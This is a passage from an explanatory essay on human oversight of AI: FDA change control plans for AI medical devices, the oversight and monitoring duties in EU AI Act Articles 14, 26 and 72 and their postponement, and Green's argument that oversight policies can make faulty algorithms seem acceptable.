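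The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on what happens when a manufacturer changes a medical device that uses AI. Normally a significant change may need a new application. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead describe future changes in advance and make them without a new application for each one. Akin's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists what the plan should include:

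- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it every year and release a new version only if it catches at least 65% of cases in a fixed test set. If the plan covered only adults and the maker later wanted to use the alert on children, it would probably need a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

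The plan covers only changes to the device, so it doesn't address drift caused by a change in the patients. Because the plan concerns the manufacturer, a hospital that chooses its own alert threshold still needs someone to watch how many alerts its nurses get.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is relevant to all three roles. Its main oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Union, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

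The clauses fit the roles as follows. Article 72, on monitoring after release, is included because it gives the provider an owner's duties.

| Requirement | Role it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 14: people can understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | System owner, mostly | How large a change calls for action |
| Art. 14: people can interpret an output, stay aware of automation bias, and override | Domain expert or policy reviewer | Whether they should see the AI's answer first |
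| Art. 14: people can stop the system | System owner | Who does the work while it is stopped |
| Art. 14: two people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions | Policy reviewer | What evidence each must check |
| Art. 26: overseers have competence, training, authority and support | All three | How to test competence, and how many staff are enough |
| Art. 26: the deployer monitors the system and suspends it if it may be dangerous | System owner at the deployer | How often to check, and what to measure |
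| Art. 72: the provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | System owner at the provider | Most of the method |

Article 14 doesn't distinguish an expert from a reviewer. An underwriter who sees a case before the model's score and a compliance reviewer who opens a finished proposal could both have what it requires. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a company could train its reviewers well but give them too many cases. The requirement for "support" might rule that out, but the article doesn't set a maximum caseload.

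Designers only have to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which may not be enough, as the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested. A provider could meet the requirement with an on-screen warning without anyone checking whether overseers catch more mistakes.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

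The wording of the two articles hasn't changed, but the Commission can limit Article 14 for some products if the safety laws for those products protect people at least as well. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans under Article 72, only three months before the main duties begin for companies with credit models. Article 72 isn't on the list of postponed provisions, but in practice it probably can't apply yet because the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed.

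Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage useful repairs. If the lender's model starts to drift in 2028, a major redesign to fix it would bring it under the Act. It isn't clear whether retraining the same model on newer data would count as a significant change.

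In the meantime, companies must support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, so a company no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and it doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. From December 2027, Article 26 will set a higher standard for the lender's overseers, who must have the necessary competence.

The amended Act also helps providers whose high-risk systems use rented models, because a company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider.

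### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable.

The second flaw follows from the first. A government agency wants to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes. Critics object, and the agency promises that a trained official will make the final decision. The promise answers the objection, so the agency adopts the algorithm without fixing it. If officials miss the mistakes, people are harmed, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the decision. Without the promise, the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or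 abandon it.

This objection is stronger than the complaint that human review often fails. Even a reviewer who catches a few mistakes could leave the public worse off if the agency would never have adopted the algorithm without a reviewer. A heavy workload can make review more likely to fail. In 2025 Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

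His remedy is what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages:

1. The agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. This includes weighing how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is.
2. The public must be able to review that justification, and a democratic process must approve it before the agency can adopt the algorithm.

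Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the failures come from bad conditions, which the law can improve. Sterz and colleagues developed their four conditions partly to fill a gap they saw in the AI Act, which mandates oversight without specifying when it is effective. A reviewer with one minute per case and no power to refuse fails at least two of these conditions, which is a reason to change the job before giving up on the reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* similarly treats the design of overseers' work as a neglected part of the problem.

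Green accepts that oversight may improve. His criticism concerns people who oversee individual decisions, so it applies much more to underwriters and compliance reviewers than to system owners, and it largely doesn't apply to the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72. That monitoring could even expose a faulty algorithm that individual reviewers had made look acceptable.

The defenders are right that conditions matter, but meeting them doesn't prove that people catch mistakes. A company could provide the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires without measuring how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Requiring evidence, as Green demands, would fill that gap at a modest cost. Before relying on its reviewers, the lender could plant 60 errors in their cases and count how many they catch. On the earlier figures, reviewers have to catch about 32% of errors to be worth their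 cost, so a result of 20% would be a good reason to redesign the review or fix the software first. Utah's agreements with prescribing companies apply part of this idea by starting with full review.

The second stage is harder to apply outside government, because a private lender has no voters to ask. A regulator could approve the evidence instead, though it would need far more staff to do this for every lender. Public approval also takes time, and delay does harm when the existing process is bad. If an agency's officials are wrong in 12% of cases and a proposed algorithm would reduce that to 8%, a year's delay affecting 50,000 cases would lead to 2,000 additional mistakes. An agency could use the same arithmetic to rush through a poorly tested algorithm, so it should have to publish the test results along with the estimate.
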